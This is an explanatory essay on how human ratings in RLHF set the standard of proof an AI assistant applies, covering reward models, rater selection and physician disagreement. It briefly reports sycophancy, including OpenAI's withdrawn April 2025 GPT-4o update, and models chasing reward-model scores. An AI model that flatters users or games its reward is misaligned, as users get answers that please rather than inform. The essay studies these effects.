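# Whose Standard of Proof User Ratings Train into AI Assistants

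## How ratings train an assistant, and what a standard of proof means here

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. Their makers first train them on large collections of writing, then adjust them, partly using people's judgements of their answers. This adjustment is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The judgements come from paid workers who compare answers, users who click thumbs up or down, and occasionally members of the public consulted on how an assistant should behave. Training on these judgements shapes the answers that everyone who uses the assistant receives.

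One of those habits is applying a standard of proof. The standard covers how probable a claim must be, on the evidence, before the assistant asserts or endorses it, and what kinds of evidence count. If someone asks whether a certain supplement helps with sleep, the standard affects whether the assistant says that it does, says that it probably does, reports that the trials disagree, or declines to endorse the claim. People hold different views on both parts of the standard, and raters bring their views to the answers they judge, whether or not anyone asks about them.

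### From a rating to a changed model

After only its first stage of training, a language model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage, continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, some dated events and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

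The later training begins with worked examples of questions and good answers, about 10,000 of them in the classic recipe, which OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Next, the base model, meaning the model as it stands before the step in question, writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people say which is better or score each one. When several people have judged the same answers, the developer has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, before training can use them; Coyne (2026) lists this as a separate stage in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The resulting records of which answer people judged better are called preference data.

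No company could afford to have people read every answer a model produces in training, so developers build a stand-in. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, the score. Developers train it on the preference data until its scores predict people's choices. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers 1 and 2 the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

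$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Each answer has a hidden strength, $e^r$, where $r$ is its score. Its chance of beating another answer is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time, by 2 points about 88%, and by 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

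Only the difference between scores matters here. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so no score marks the point at which an answer is well enough supported to assert. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The strength of a rater's preference also tends to be lost. In one early Anthropic project, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training used only which answer they preferred. Views about evidence therefore enter the data indirectly, through pairs in which one answer asserts a claim and the other hedges it with words like "probably" or "the evidence is mixed".

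Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes new answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up with answers that score well and that people would not in fact like. Developers guard against this with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. In Lambert's notation the aim is to maximise

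$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{base model})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old ones. A large β holds the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it run after reward.

The solution to this problem multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from this solution, but its β is the inverse of Lambert's β. Real training algorithms only approximate the solution, but it is good enough to show what a rating does.

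Suppose a base model answers the supplement question with a flat yes 30 per cent of the time and with a hedge the other 70. Raters pick the flat yes in 73 comparisons out of 100, which gives it a reward lead of about 1. With β at 1, training lifts the flat yes from 30 to 54 per cent of answers. With β at 0.5 it reaches 76 per cent, and with β at 0.25 it reaches 96. So an answer that raters preferred in under three quarters of comparisons can become nearly the only one anybody gets, including the people who would have picked the hedge. If the base model instead gives the flat yes only once in a hundred answers, the same reward lead with β at 1 raises it to just under 3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that, for a given reward lead, the shift is largest when the base model is split fairly evenly between the two answers and almost nothing when it hardly ever gives one of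 them.

Developers now vary this basic recipe a good deal. Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use automatic checks of correctness as the reward. Other language models also supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, though Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public. Ratings probably matter most where no automatic check exists, such as in deciding whether the evidence for a contested dietary claim is good enough to assert it.

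### Three ways in, and two uses

People's judgements enter training through three channels. Paid raters, whom developers usually hire through specialist firms, compare or score answers under written instructions. Thumbs data consists of ordinary users' clicks, stored with the conversations they rate. A thumb rates one answer rather than comparing two, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply to it directly, but other training methods can use such ratings. The third channel is public consultation. Coyne's example is Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen because it is representative or has some other claim to legitimacy, picks the principles an assistant should follow. A language model then judges answers by those principles in place of a rater. Participants judge rules and may never see an answer, so they could in principle set a standard of proof explicitly, whereas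 raters and users who click thumbs can only set one implicitly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first is as a reward in training. OpenAI trains on several reward signals together, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. It added a signal based on thumbs data in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. The second use is in deciding whether to launch a finished version. OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

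A training reward changes the model itself through many small adjustments. A test between finished versions can only pass on a habit that one of them already has, but it can still change the standard of proof that the public encounters. If the version that asserts things more freely gets more thumbs-up ratings, it is more likely to launch, even if no such ratings were used to train it. Users cannot tell from the button how their click will be used, since, as Lambert says, some applications train on such feedback and others only use it to compare models.

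### The standard of proof as a threshold

Courts have used explicit standards of proof for centuries. In most civil cases the claimant must win on the balance of probabilities, which lawyers and philosophers commonly read as a probability above 0.5. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts resist putting a number on that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives 0.95 as a typical proposal. The two standards can lead to different outcomes over the same killing. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victim's family then won a civil suit against him.

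Where should the number come from? A standard answer is that it comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Say that affirming a falsehood costs A and withholding a truth costs B, and that the claim has probability p on the evidence. Affirming it goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Withholding it goes wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of pB. Affirming is the cheaper course when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which rearranges to

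$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If a false affirmation is nine times as bad as a withheld truth, then A = 9, B = 1, and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, applies the same reasoning to the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, and gets 10/11, about 0.91.

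The derivation shows how two people can read the same studies, agree that a treatment has a 70 per cent chance of working, and still disagree on whether an assistant should say that it works. They can give A and B different values without either of them misreading the evidence. A doctor who has watched patients give up effective drugs for a useless one will set A high, while someone who spent years ill before hearing of a remedy that helped will set B high.

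It also suggests that the standard of proof should depend on the stakes. Günther accepts this for courts, with murder requiring stronger proof than shoplifting because the wrongful punishment would be worse. But in actual criminal law, as Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, the same standard governs war crimes at the International Criminal Court and petty theft in a local court. The case for a single standard looks weaker for an assistant, which answers questions about both drug doses and film release dates. Training does not require a single standard either, because a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt and so could learn different standards for different topics, provided that the raters apply them.

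When A is 1 and B is 4, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2, so the assistant would affirm claims that are four times as likely to be false as true. Günther considers thresholds below one half a problem for a theory of legal proof and sets up his costs to rule them out. The problem is smaller for an assistant, because it has more than two options. It can tell someone that the smell might be a gas leak and that they should leave the house, without asserting that there is a leak. The threshold can therefore be high for a flat assertion and low for a hedged warning, which is one reason it matters so much how raters treat hedges.

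At a threshold of 0.9, no more than about one affirmation in ten should be false if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that claims given a 90 per cent chance are true about 90 per cent of the time. But the ratio of false affirmations to withheld truths need not be one to nine. That ratio depends on how the probabilities are spread over the cases that come up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for verdicts.

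### Criterion and discrimination

An assistant that starts to endorse more falsehoods may have lowered its bar, or it may have become worse at telling true from false. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Discrimination is how well someone tells true cases from false ones. The criterion is how readily they say yes, and a lower criterion means more yeses of both kinds, right and wrong. Here are three imaginary models, each of which has judged 100 true claims and 100 false ones:

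| Model | True claims affirmed | False claims affirmed | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 7 | 143 |
| Lenient | 93 | 50 | 143 |
| Muddled | 69 | 50 | 119 |

The lenient model affirms seven times as many falsehoods as the strict one but is no worse at telling true from false. The usual measure of discrimination, d′, converts the rates at which a model affirms truths and falsehoods into distances on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. It is 1.48 for both models. Both also give the same number of correct verdicts, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy on a balanced set of claims would show no change if training turned the lenient model into the strict one. The muddled model affirms exactly as many falsehoods as the lenient one, but it does so because it discriminates poorly, with a d′ of 0.50. Raising its bar would make it affirm fewer truths, and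 it already affirms fewer than the lenient model.

Which of the first two models is better depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. If both kinds have a weight of 1, each model's mistakes total 57, and a threshold somewhere between theirs would give a lower total. If false affirmations have a weight of 9 instead, the strict model's total is 113 and the lenient model's is 457.

Studies of people judging factual claims also find that discrimination and criterion are separate. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge true and false statements about politics in one study and about COVID-19 vaccines in another. They call discrimination "truth sensitivity" and the criterion an "acceptance threshold". People who scored higher on cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking had better truth sensitivity. Acceptance thresholds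 accounted for a good share of who believed false statements, but had no robust link with any of the 15 traits measured, so a questionnaire on those traits would do little to identify raters with a low threshold. The researchers also looked at myside bias, which in these terms is a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own opinions, so a rater who has it has no single standard of proof to pass on to an assistant.

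The 2024 meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* pooled 31 studies in which 11,561 people judged news headlines, and found that the two quantities were associated with partly different characteristics. Older people and more analytical thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones and more cautious about calling a headline true. People were more willing to call a headline true if they had more education, had seen it before, or found that it fit their politics.

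In language models, too, the criterion and d′ are mostly separate, though not completely. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes attempts to push models towards one response or the other. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not already concentrated at one extreme, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only 3. Over all 72 comparisons, d′ shifted detectably in 28, though by little on average and in no consistent direction. The criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model, so a figure measured under one wording may not hold under another. These results don't establish that training on ratings moves only the criterion, but they do make it sensible to measure the criterion separately.

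A shift in the criterion is not quite the same as a change in the standard of proof, because the criterion also depends on how often the judge expects claims to be true. Suppose a judge sets the bar at 0.9, affirming a claim only when the odds that it is true are at least nine to one. If half of the claims that come up are true, the judge needs evidence nine times as probable under truth as under falsity. If nine in ten are true, the judge starts at nine to one and needs hardly any evidence. Hubeny and colleagues mention that people's acceptance thresholds are generally low, and they cite the explanation that most of what people encounter is true. An assistant that says yes more often after training might therefore have a lower bar, or it might just treat users' claims as more likely to be true from the outset. Models also don't use such expectations reliably. When *Represented but misread*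 gave models an explicit base rate, the base models adjusted their answers too little, while the later-trained versions of two of them, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, overshot the benchmark by an amount that depended on the wording.

### Which evidence counts

People also differ over which evidence should count. Legal theorists have a well-known set of puzzles about this. In one, a bus runs down a colour-blind pedestrian in a town where one company, Blue Bus, owns 80 per cent of the buses. The chance that the bus belonged to Blue Bus is 0.8, well over the civil threshold, but most people think the pedestrian should not win a suit against the company on that figure alone. In a more extreme version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but people are still reluctant to convict him.

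The same people accept an eyewitness much more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments confirm this preference and that it also appears outside the law. Theorists disagree about whether it is reasonable. A minority call it a bias and point out that eyewitnesses are often wrong. Most try to justify it, for example by arguing that bare statistics would count equally against any prisoner in the yard, whatever he did, or that a case based only on statistics lacks evidence that a proper investigation would be expected to produce. If any of these justifications succeeds, a standard of proof is more than a probability threshold, because some evidence can meet the threshold and still not be enough.

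The same problem arises with questions to an assistant, where the evidence is personal testimony, official sources and controlled trials instead of eyewitnesses and bus fleets. Suppose fifty people say that a herbal remedy cured their migraines, and one controlled trial found no effect. Two raters start from even odds, and both want a probability of at least 0.9 before an assistant says that the remedy works. The first thinks the testimonies are nineteen times as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't, distrusts the trial, and gets 0.95. The second gives the testimonies no weight, thinks the trial result is nine times as likely if the remedy doesn't work as if it does, and gets 0.1. They want opposite answers even though they have the same threshold, and changing that threshold would make them agree only if it fell below 0.1 or rose above 0.95.

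Their ratings don't show which kind of disagreement lies behind a preference. When the first rater prefers the answer that recommends the remedy, the record is the same as it would be for someone who shares the second rater's view of trials and testimony but sets a very low bar. The reward model receives only the prompt, the two answers and the winner. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, someone would have to ask the raters for their reasons, or show them pairs of answers in which the strength of the evidence varies but its kind stays the same.

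## How paid raters are chosen, instructed and checked

Raters' preferences reach the reward model without their reasons, but developers influence those reasons beforehand. They decide whom to hire as raters, what to tell them, how much checking to expect of them and whose ratings to keep. Three papers describe these decisions in some detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) covers OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) covers an early Anthropic assistant. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) covers Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answered questions using web searches. The companies may work quite differently today, but the papers show where views about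 evidence entered the process.

### Who gets into the pool

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22 per cent (about four people) were Filipino, another 22 per cent were Bangladeshi and 17 per cent were American. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Almost nine in ten had a degree, though none had a doctorate.

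Anthropic recruited mainly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and took only US workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80 per cent of the data. Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep by reading the workers' conversations with the model and looking for sophistication and variety. They chose US workers largely because they had also tried international workers and thought the quality considerably lower, a judgement based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

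DeepMind accepted as raters only UK residents who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. Of those accepted, 81 per cent were white and 48 per cent were under 35. This pool was much larger than the other two, since a well-being survey on one of the rating tasks covered 209 people.

There is only indirect evidence on whether such differences affect the standard of proof. If the age and education results from the meta-analysis of headline judgements described earlier also hold for an assistant's answers, young, well-educated pools would lean towards a low criterion. The skew towards youth was common at the time. *LaMDA* (2022), on a Google dialogue model, reports that raters aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented and warns that the pool may not reflect the model's users.

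Myside bias could make a pool's politics matter too. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) surveyed about 600 US workers on Mechanical Turk. About 47 per cent placed their views closer to the Democrats, 22.5 per cent preferred to vote Republican, and under 6 per cent called themselves very conservative. But a pool of 20 people, like Anthropic's, can differ from those 600 in any direction, and two or three prolific workers with unusual ideas about evidence could affect it more than the leanings of the whole platform.

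### What the instructions count as true

OpenAI told raters in its final evaluations that a truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. It should not make clearly false statements, promote conspiracies or include "information with questionable authenticity". In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer should reject the premise, because she never went, rather than say that this isn't totally clear. A hedge therefore counts as a fault when the claim is plainly false. The guidance is much less definite about a claim with, say, a 60 per cent chance of being true, which one rater might call questionable and another might not.

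Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. In its longer instructions, it told them to be suspicious of strong factual claims and statistics, and to expect the assistant to be humbler and recommend expert advice on important or sensitive questions. Its worked examples also favoured modest claims. In one, about introducing a new dog to the family cat, Anthropic rejected a confident answer that cited a made-up figure of 70 per cent and promised a technique that always works. It praised an answer that suggested going slowly and seeing a professional if serious problems arose.

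DeepMind split good behaviour into 23 short rules and asked about them separately. Several of these rules amount to a standard of proof, and they set it at very different heights:

- Sparrow should make only statements that "could plausibly be true". A claim with a one-in-four chance would probably pass.
- It should not offer medical advice or give an impression of medical expertise, and should suggest a doctor instead, although it may discuss general questions about biology and medicine. No amount of evidence makes personal medical advice acceptable under this rule.
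- It should not endorse conspiracy theories, or views that people commonly consider to be conspiracy theories. This depends on a claim's reputation. An accurate claim with a bad name would still break the rule.

DeepMind's researchers based the conspiracy rule on Wikipedia's page about conspiracy theories and consulted an in-house lawyer on the medical rule. Raters who applied these rules therefore passed on judgements that Wikipedia's editors and the lawyer had helped to form.

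In one test, raters agreed more when the rules were specific. Two raters independently judged each dialogue against a list of specific harm rules and against a single general rule forbidding harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.53 for whether the dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it broke the general one. The test was about harm rather than truth, and raters can agree on a bad rule, but the result fits the idea that narrow questions leave raters less room to apply their own standards.

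However, many of the people who compared Sparrow's answers had never worked on the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that some unknowingly preferred answers that broke the rules. Sparrow's training then added together the scores from both kinds of rating.

### Whether raters look things up

Raters who don't check a claim must judge it by what they already believe and how the answer reads, rather than by the evidence. Anthropic's longer instructions told workers to fact-check specific claims, but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much of this. Workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, even though clicking would have shown this.

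Pay may have affected how carefully raters checked answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned a fee per task, which Bai and colleagues note encouraged quicker conversations. Upwork contractors could earn an hourly wage, but they supplied only 15 to 20 per cent of the regular workers' comparisons. Someone paid by the task loses money by spending ten minutes checking a medical claim, so raters choose the answer that sounds right more often.

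Some researchers tell raters not to check the answers they judge. For part of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers compared pairs of answers about 266 common misconceptions, with five people judging each pair. They saw the prompt and both answers, and were told to choose the better answer without consulting outside sources. This was useful for that study because it showed which answers people prefer when they don't look anything up. A reward model trained on such data would learn which answers seem right to people who haven't checked.

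When DeepMind's Sparrow searched the web, raters saw its answer beside a passage of up to about 500 characters from one page. They were asked whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it, meaning that the passage convinced them the answer was correct. The second question therefore relied on each rater's own standard of proof. Raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and supported in 78 per cent of the cases where it gave evidence.

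This procedure also limited what could count as evidence. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for statistical evidence from many sources, and that they did not study whether the sources were trustworthy. Sparrow could quote internet forums, and it often found convincing passages to support medical answers that its rules forbade. A testimonial fits into 500 characters more easily than the results of a dozen conflicting trials. The researchers also say that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement followed from its evidence.

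Raters' views on when evidence was needed were not very stable either. Before seeing the answer, they said whether Sparrow should search, and in 7 per cent of cases they wanted evidence and got none. In about half of those cases, they decided after reading the answer that evidence would not have helped. Perhaps the answer showed there was nothing to look up, or perhaps its fluency made checking seem less necessary. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

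### One claim under two instructions

OpenAI instructed raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Suppose a user asks whether magnesium helps with sleep, and the trials are few, small and conflicting. Answer A says it does, because it calms the nervous system, and recommends 300 milligrams an hour before bed. Answer B says it may help some people but the trials conflict, and anyone with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. The rater thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that magnesium works. She finds B more accurate but A more useful, because A tells the user what to do.

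She prefers A under the training priorities and B under the evaluation priorities. The evaluation instructions let raters prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, but not in high-stakes areas, which OpenAI lists as including medical advice. On a question about houseplants, she could have used this exception to choose the confident answer.

Her opinion of magnesium is the same in both cases, but the reward model would learn to score a different answer higher in each. In the previous section's example, with β at 1, training raised the flat yes from 30 to 54 per cent of answers. If a different instruction made just as many raters prefer the hedge, the flat yes would fall to about 14 per cent. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on ratings made under the first set of priorities, then evaluated it with ratings made under the second.

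DeepMind's questions would have produced several labels for answer A. If the answer came with a passage from a supplement seller's website, the rater might mark it plausible and supported. She would probably also mark it as breaking the medical rule, because it recommends a dose. Developers could then see the conflict in the data and decide later how much weight to give each label.

### Test questions and agreement filters

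Bai and colleagues describe two checks that developers commonly use on raters. Researchers label a small set of examples themselves, mix these "golden" items in with the ordinary work, and compare each rater's answers with their own. They also check whether raters agree with one another. Raters learn to match the golden answers, and new raters learn to match experienced ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the same two checks and says that developers keep only the raters whose answers closely match the experts'.

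How much screening affects the standard of proof depends on which questions are in the test. DeepMind gave its raters 5 to 10 practice tasks, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. It then used only data from people who passed at least 75 per cent of a set of comprehension checks, which were examples whose answer should be clear to anyone who had understood the task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling interview quotes, chose its four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. Such questions identify careless or confused raters, but they are little help in predicting how someone would rate a contested claim, because the tests rarely include one. However, a practice task that features a disputed claim and explains the official answer teaches raters the developer's standard directly.

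OpenAI compared candidates' rankings of answers with its researchers' rankings, and applied a soft cutoff at 75 per cent agreement. Whether a cutoff like this removes people for their standard of proof comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a careful candidate agrees with the researchers on 85 per cent of ordinary pairs. In a share $s$ of the test pairs, the better answer depends on how much evidence a claim needs. The candidate takes the opposite view on those and agrees only 15 per cent of the time. Overall agreement is

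$$0.85(1-s) + 0.15s = 0.85 - 0.7s$$

This drops below 0.75 once $s$ exceeds one seventh, or about 14 per cent. If 10 pairs in 100 are of this kind, the candidate scores 78 and gets in. If 20 are, the candidate scores 71 and may not get in. A careless candidate who shares the researchers' standard but matches them on only 71 per cent of all pairs gets the same score, so the researchers can't use the score to distinguish the two candidates.

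OpenAI's cutoff was only one of several criteria, and much of the screening concerned sensitive speech rather than factual claims. But the design still favoured the researchers' own judgements. Coyne quotes Ouyang and colleagues as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, through the instructions they wrote and the questions they answered in a shared chat room.

Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement, partly because golden answers worked poorly for open-ended conversations. Its researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. An agreement filter would have penalised them for choosing hard subjects, which include disputed factual questions, and could remove the raters most willing to deal with those questions.

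The papers report agreement in different ways, so the raw percentages are not directly comparable. The last column below roughly corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%. It treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures as choices between two answers.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Expected from guessing | Share of the distance covered |
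|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: screened raters with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues: researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 50% | 26% |
| Glaese and colleagues: raters with each other, best of three | 67% | 33% | 50% |

The second row covers a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test. Surprisingly, its members agreed with one another more than the screened raters did, by more than the reported margins of error. Selecting people who agree with the researchers evidently does not necessarily produce raters who agree with one another. Anthropic's low figure is consistent with its lack of a filter, but it compares crowdworkers with researchers, who might well have differed anyway.

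Developers also discard some individual judgements. OpenAI dropped ties before training its reward model, and Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest preference. A rater who thinks a flat yes and a hedged answer are about equally good therefore has no effect on the result, and the data over-represent people with firm views either way.

### What is known about current pools

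Rater pools have grown much larger since 2022. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, compares them to the people who rate Google's search results. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, thousands of contractors assessed users' prompts and the chatbot's responses, and OpenAI removed some of them from projects for using AI to do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies involved have more than 10,000 contractors, about 250 times the size of InstructGPT's pool.

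When a contractor has a chatbot write the rating, the label reflects the chatbot's standard of proof, and the developer doesn't get the human judgement it paid for. Agreement checks might not detect this, because if several contractors consult the same chatbot, their ratings could agree unusually well.

Working conditions still leave raters to rely on their own standards. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems. Each makes it harder for raters to check a claim or to know how the developer wants them to treat a doubtful one.

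Developers now also hire specialists, such as doctors and programmers, and use rubrics, which are checklists of points that a good answer should contain. Specialists apply their profession's view of which evidence counts, though physicians also disagree among themselves. When raters use a rubric, its writer decides what counts. If the rubric awards a point for saying that the trials conflict, every rater who follows it rewards that hedge, even those who would have preferred a plain yes.

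Outsiders can learn little about how AI developers choose, instruct and check their raters. Google publishes the manual for its search raters, who number about 16,000 according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. For their current models, the leading developers of assistants do not routinely publish the full instructions on factual claims, the make-up of the rater pool, the time allowed per task, the test questions with their fixed answers, or the number of raters removed for disagreeing. Coyne finds that even the detailed papers of earlier years often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none. When a current assistant declines to say that magnesium helps with sleep, nobody outside the company can tell whether raters preferred that answer, a rubric required it, or the people who would have chosen otherwise had failed the entry test.

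## How much raters disagree about what is established

Two raters who choose different answers may have different standards of proof. They may also share a standard but find the two answers nearly equal, or one of them may have been tired. The agreement rates in the previous section, mostly between 63 and 77 per cent, can't distinguish between these causes. The cause matters to a developer because if raters' standards differ, hiring other people would change the model. If the disagreement comes from close calls and tiredness, other people would disagree about as often, and collecting more ratings per answer would average much of it out.

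### Physicians grading medical answers

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to separate the causes of disagreement among physicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with written criteria for judging a model's replies on matters such as seeking context, referring emergencies and hedging. In the part they analysed, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, reply and criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of them.

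A variance decomposition can show where the differences come from. Each "met" is scored as 1 and each "not met" as 0, and the variance is the average squared distance of these scores from their mean. The decomposition divides this variance among possible sources. It assigns part to the physicians if some of them say "met" more often than others overall, and part to the criteria if some are easier to satisfy. The remainder is assigned to the individual cases.

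| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Strict and lenient physicians account for very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

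Still, 2.4 per cent matters more than it sounds, because variance is in squared units. The square root of the variance between physicians gives a typical gap of about 6.6 percentage points between a physician's pass rate and the average of 76 per cent. A fairly strict physician would pass about 69 replies in 100 and a fairly lenient one about 82. A developer who hired only lenient physicians would therefore get noticeably more generous ratings.

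Leniency also captures only how strict a physician is overall. Two physicians could each pass 77 replies out of 100 but fail entirely different ones. They would disagree about 46 replies, yet be equally lenient. This could easily happen if one wanted trial results where the other accepted clinical experience. There is a hint of something similar in the data. When the model allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, half of the variance it had attributed to the criteria was instead attributed to how particular physicians handled particular criteria. That half was roughly 8 per cent of the total variance, over three times the share due to general leniency.

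The 81.8 per cent overstates how much physicians disagree about the same case. The model has no separate term for the case, so this share also includes variation between replies that both physicians judged good and replies that both judged bad. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the two. With scores of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree. That variance is about 0.11 here, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, about 59 of the 81.8 points reflect physicians judging the same case differently, and about 23 reflect differences between replies on which they agreed.

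### Missing facts and uncertain medicine

A lack of firm answers in medicine does not appear to explain why physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 8,526 cases that a separate group of physicians had labelled by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed on 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4 per cent of those with real medical uncertainty. They disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, and the odds of disagreement in these cases were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty.

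Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen and doesn't mention their age, kidney health or other medicines. Two physicians applying the same standard of proof can reach opposite verdicts on an answer, because one might picture a healthy thirty-year-old and the other an elderly patient on blood thinners.

When the medicine is uncertain, physicians may agree that a good reply says so. Consistent with this, criteria about hedging drew the least disagreement of the seven groups, at 19.2 per cent, and criteria about seeking context drew the most, at 30.0 per cent. However, the criteria already specified what kind of hedging to look for, so the physicians only had to judge whether a reply contained it, which is easier than deciding how much evidence a claim needs. The uncertainty labels also explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and predictions from the full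 text of each case did no better than chance.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be inconsistency. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell a settled difference of opinion from a verdict that would have changed the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

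Another limit is that 94 per cent of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement was one against one, with no majority to show whose view was unusual. The graders also all belonged to one profession, and medical training teaches people which evidence to trust. Their similar leniency may reflect that training and their use of written criteria more than a tendency among raters in general.

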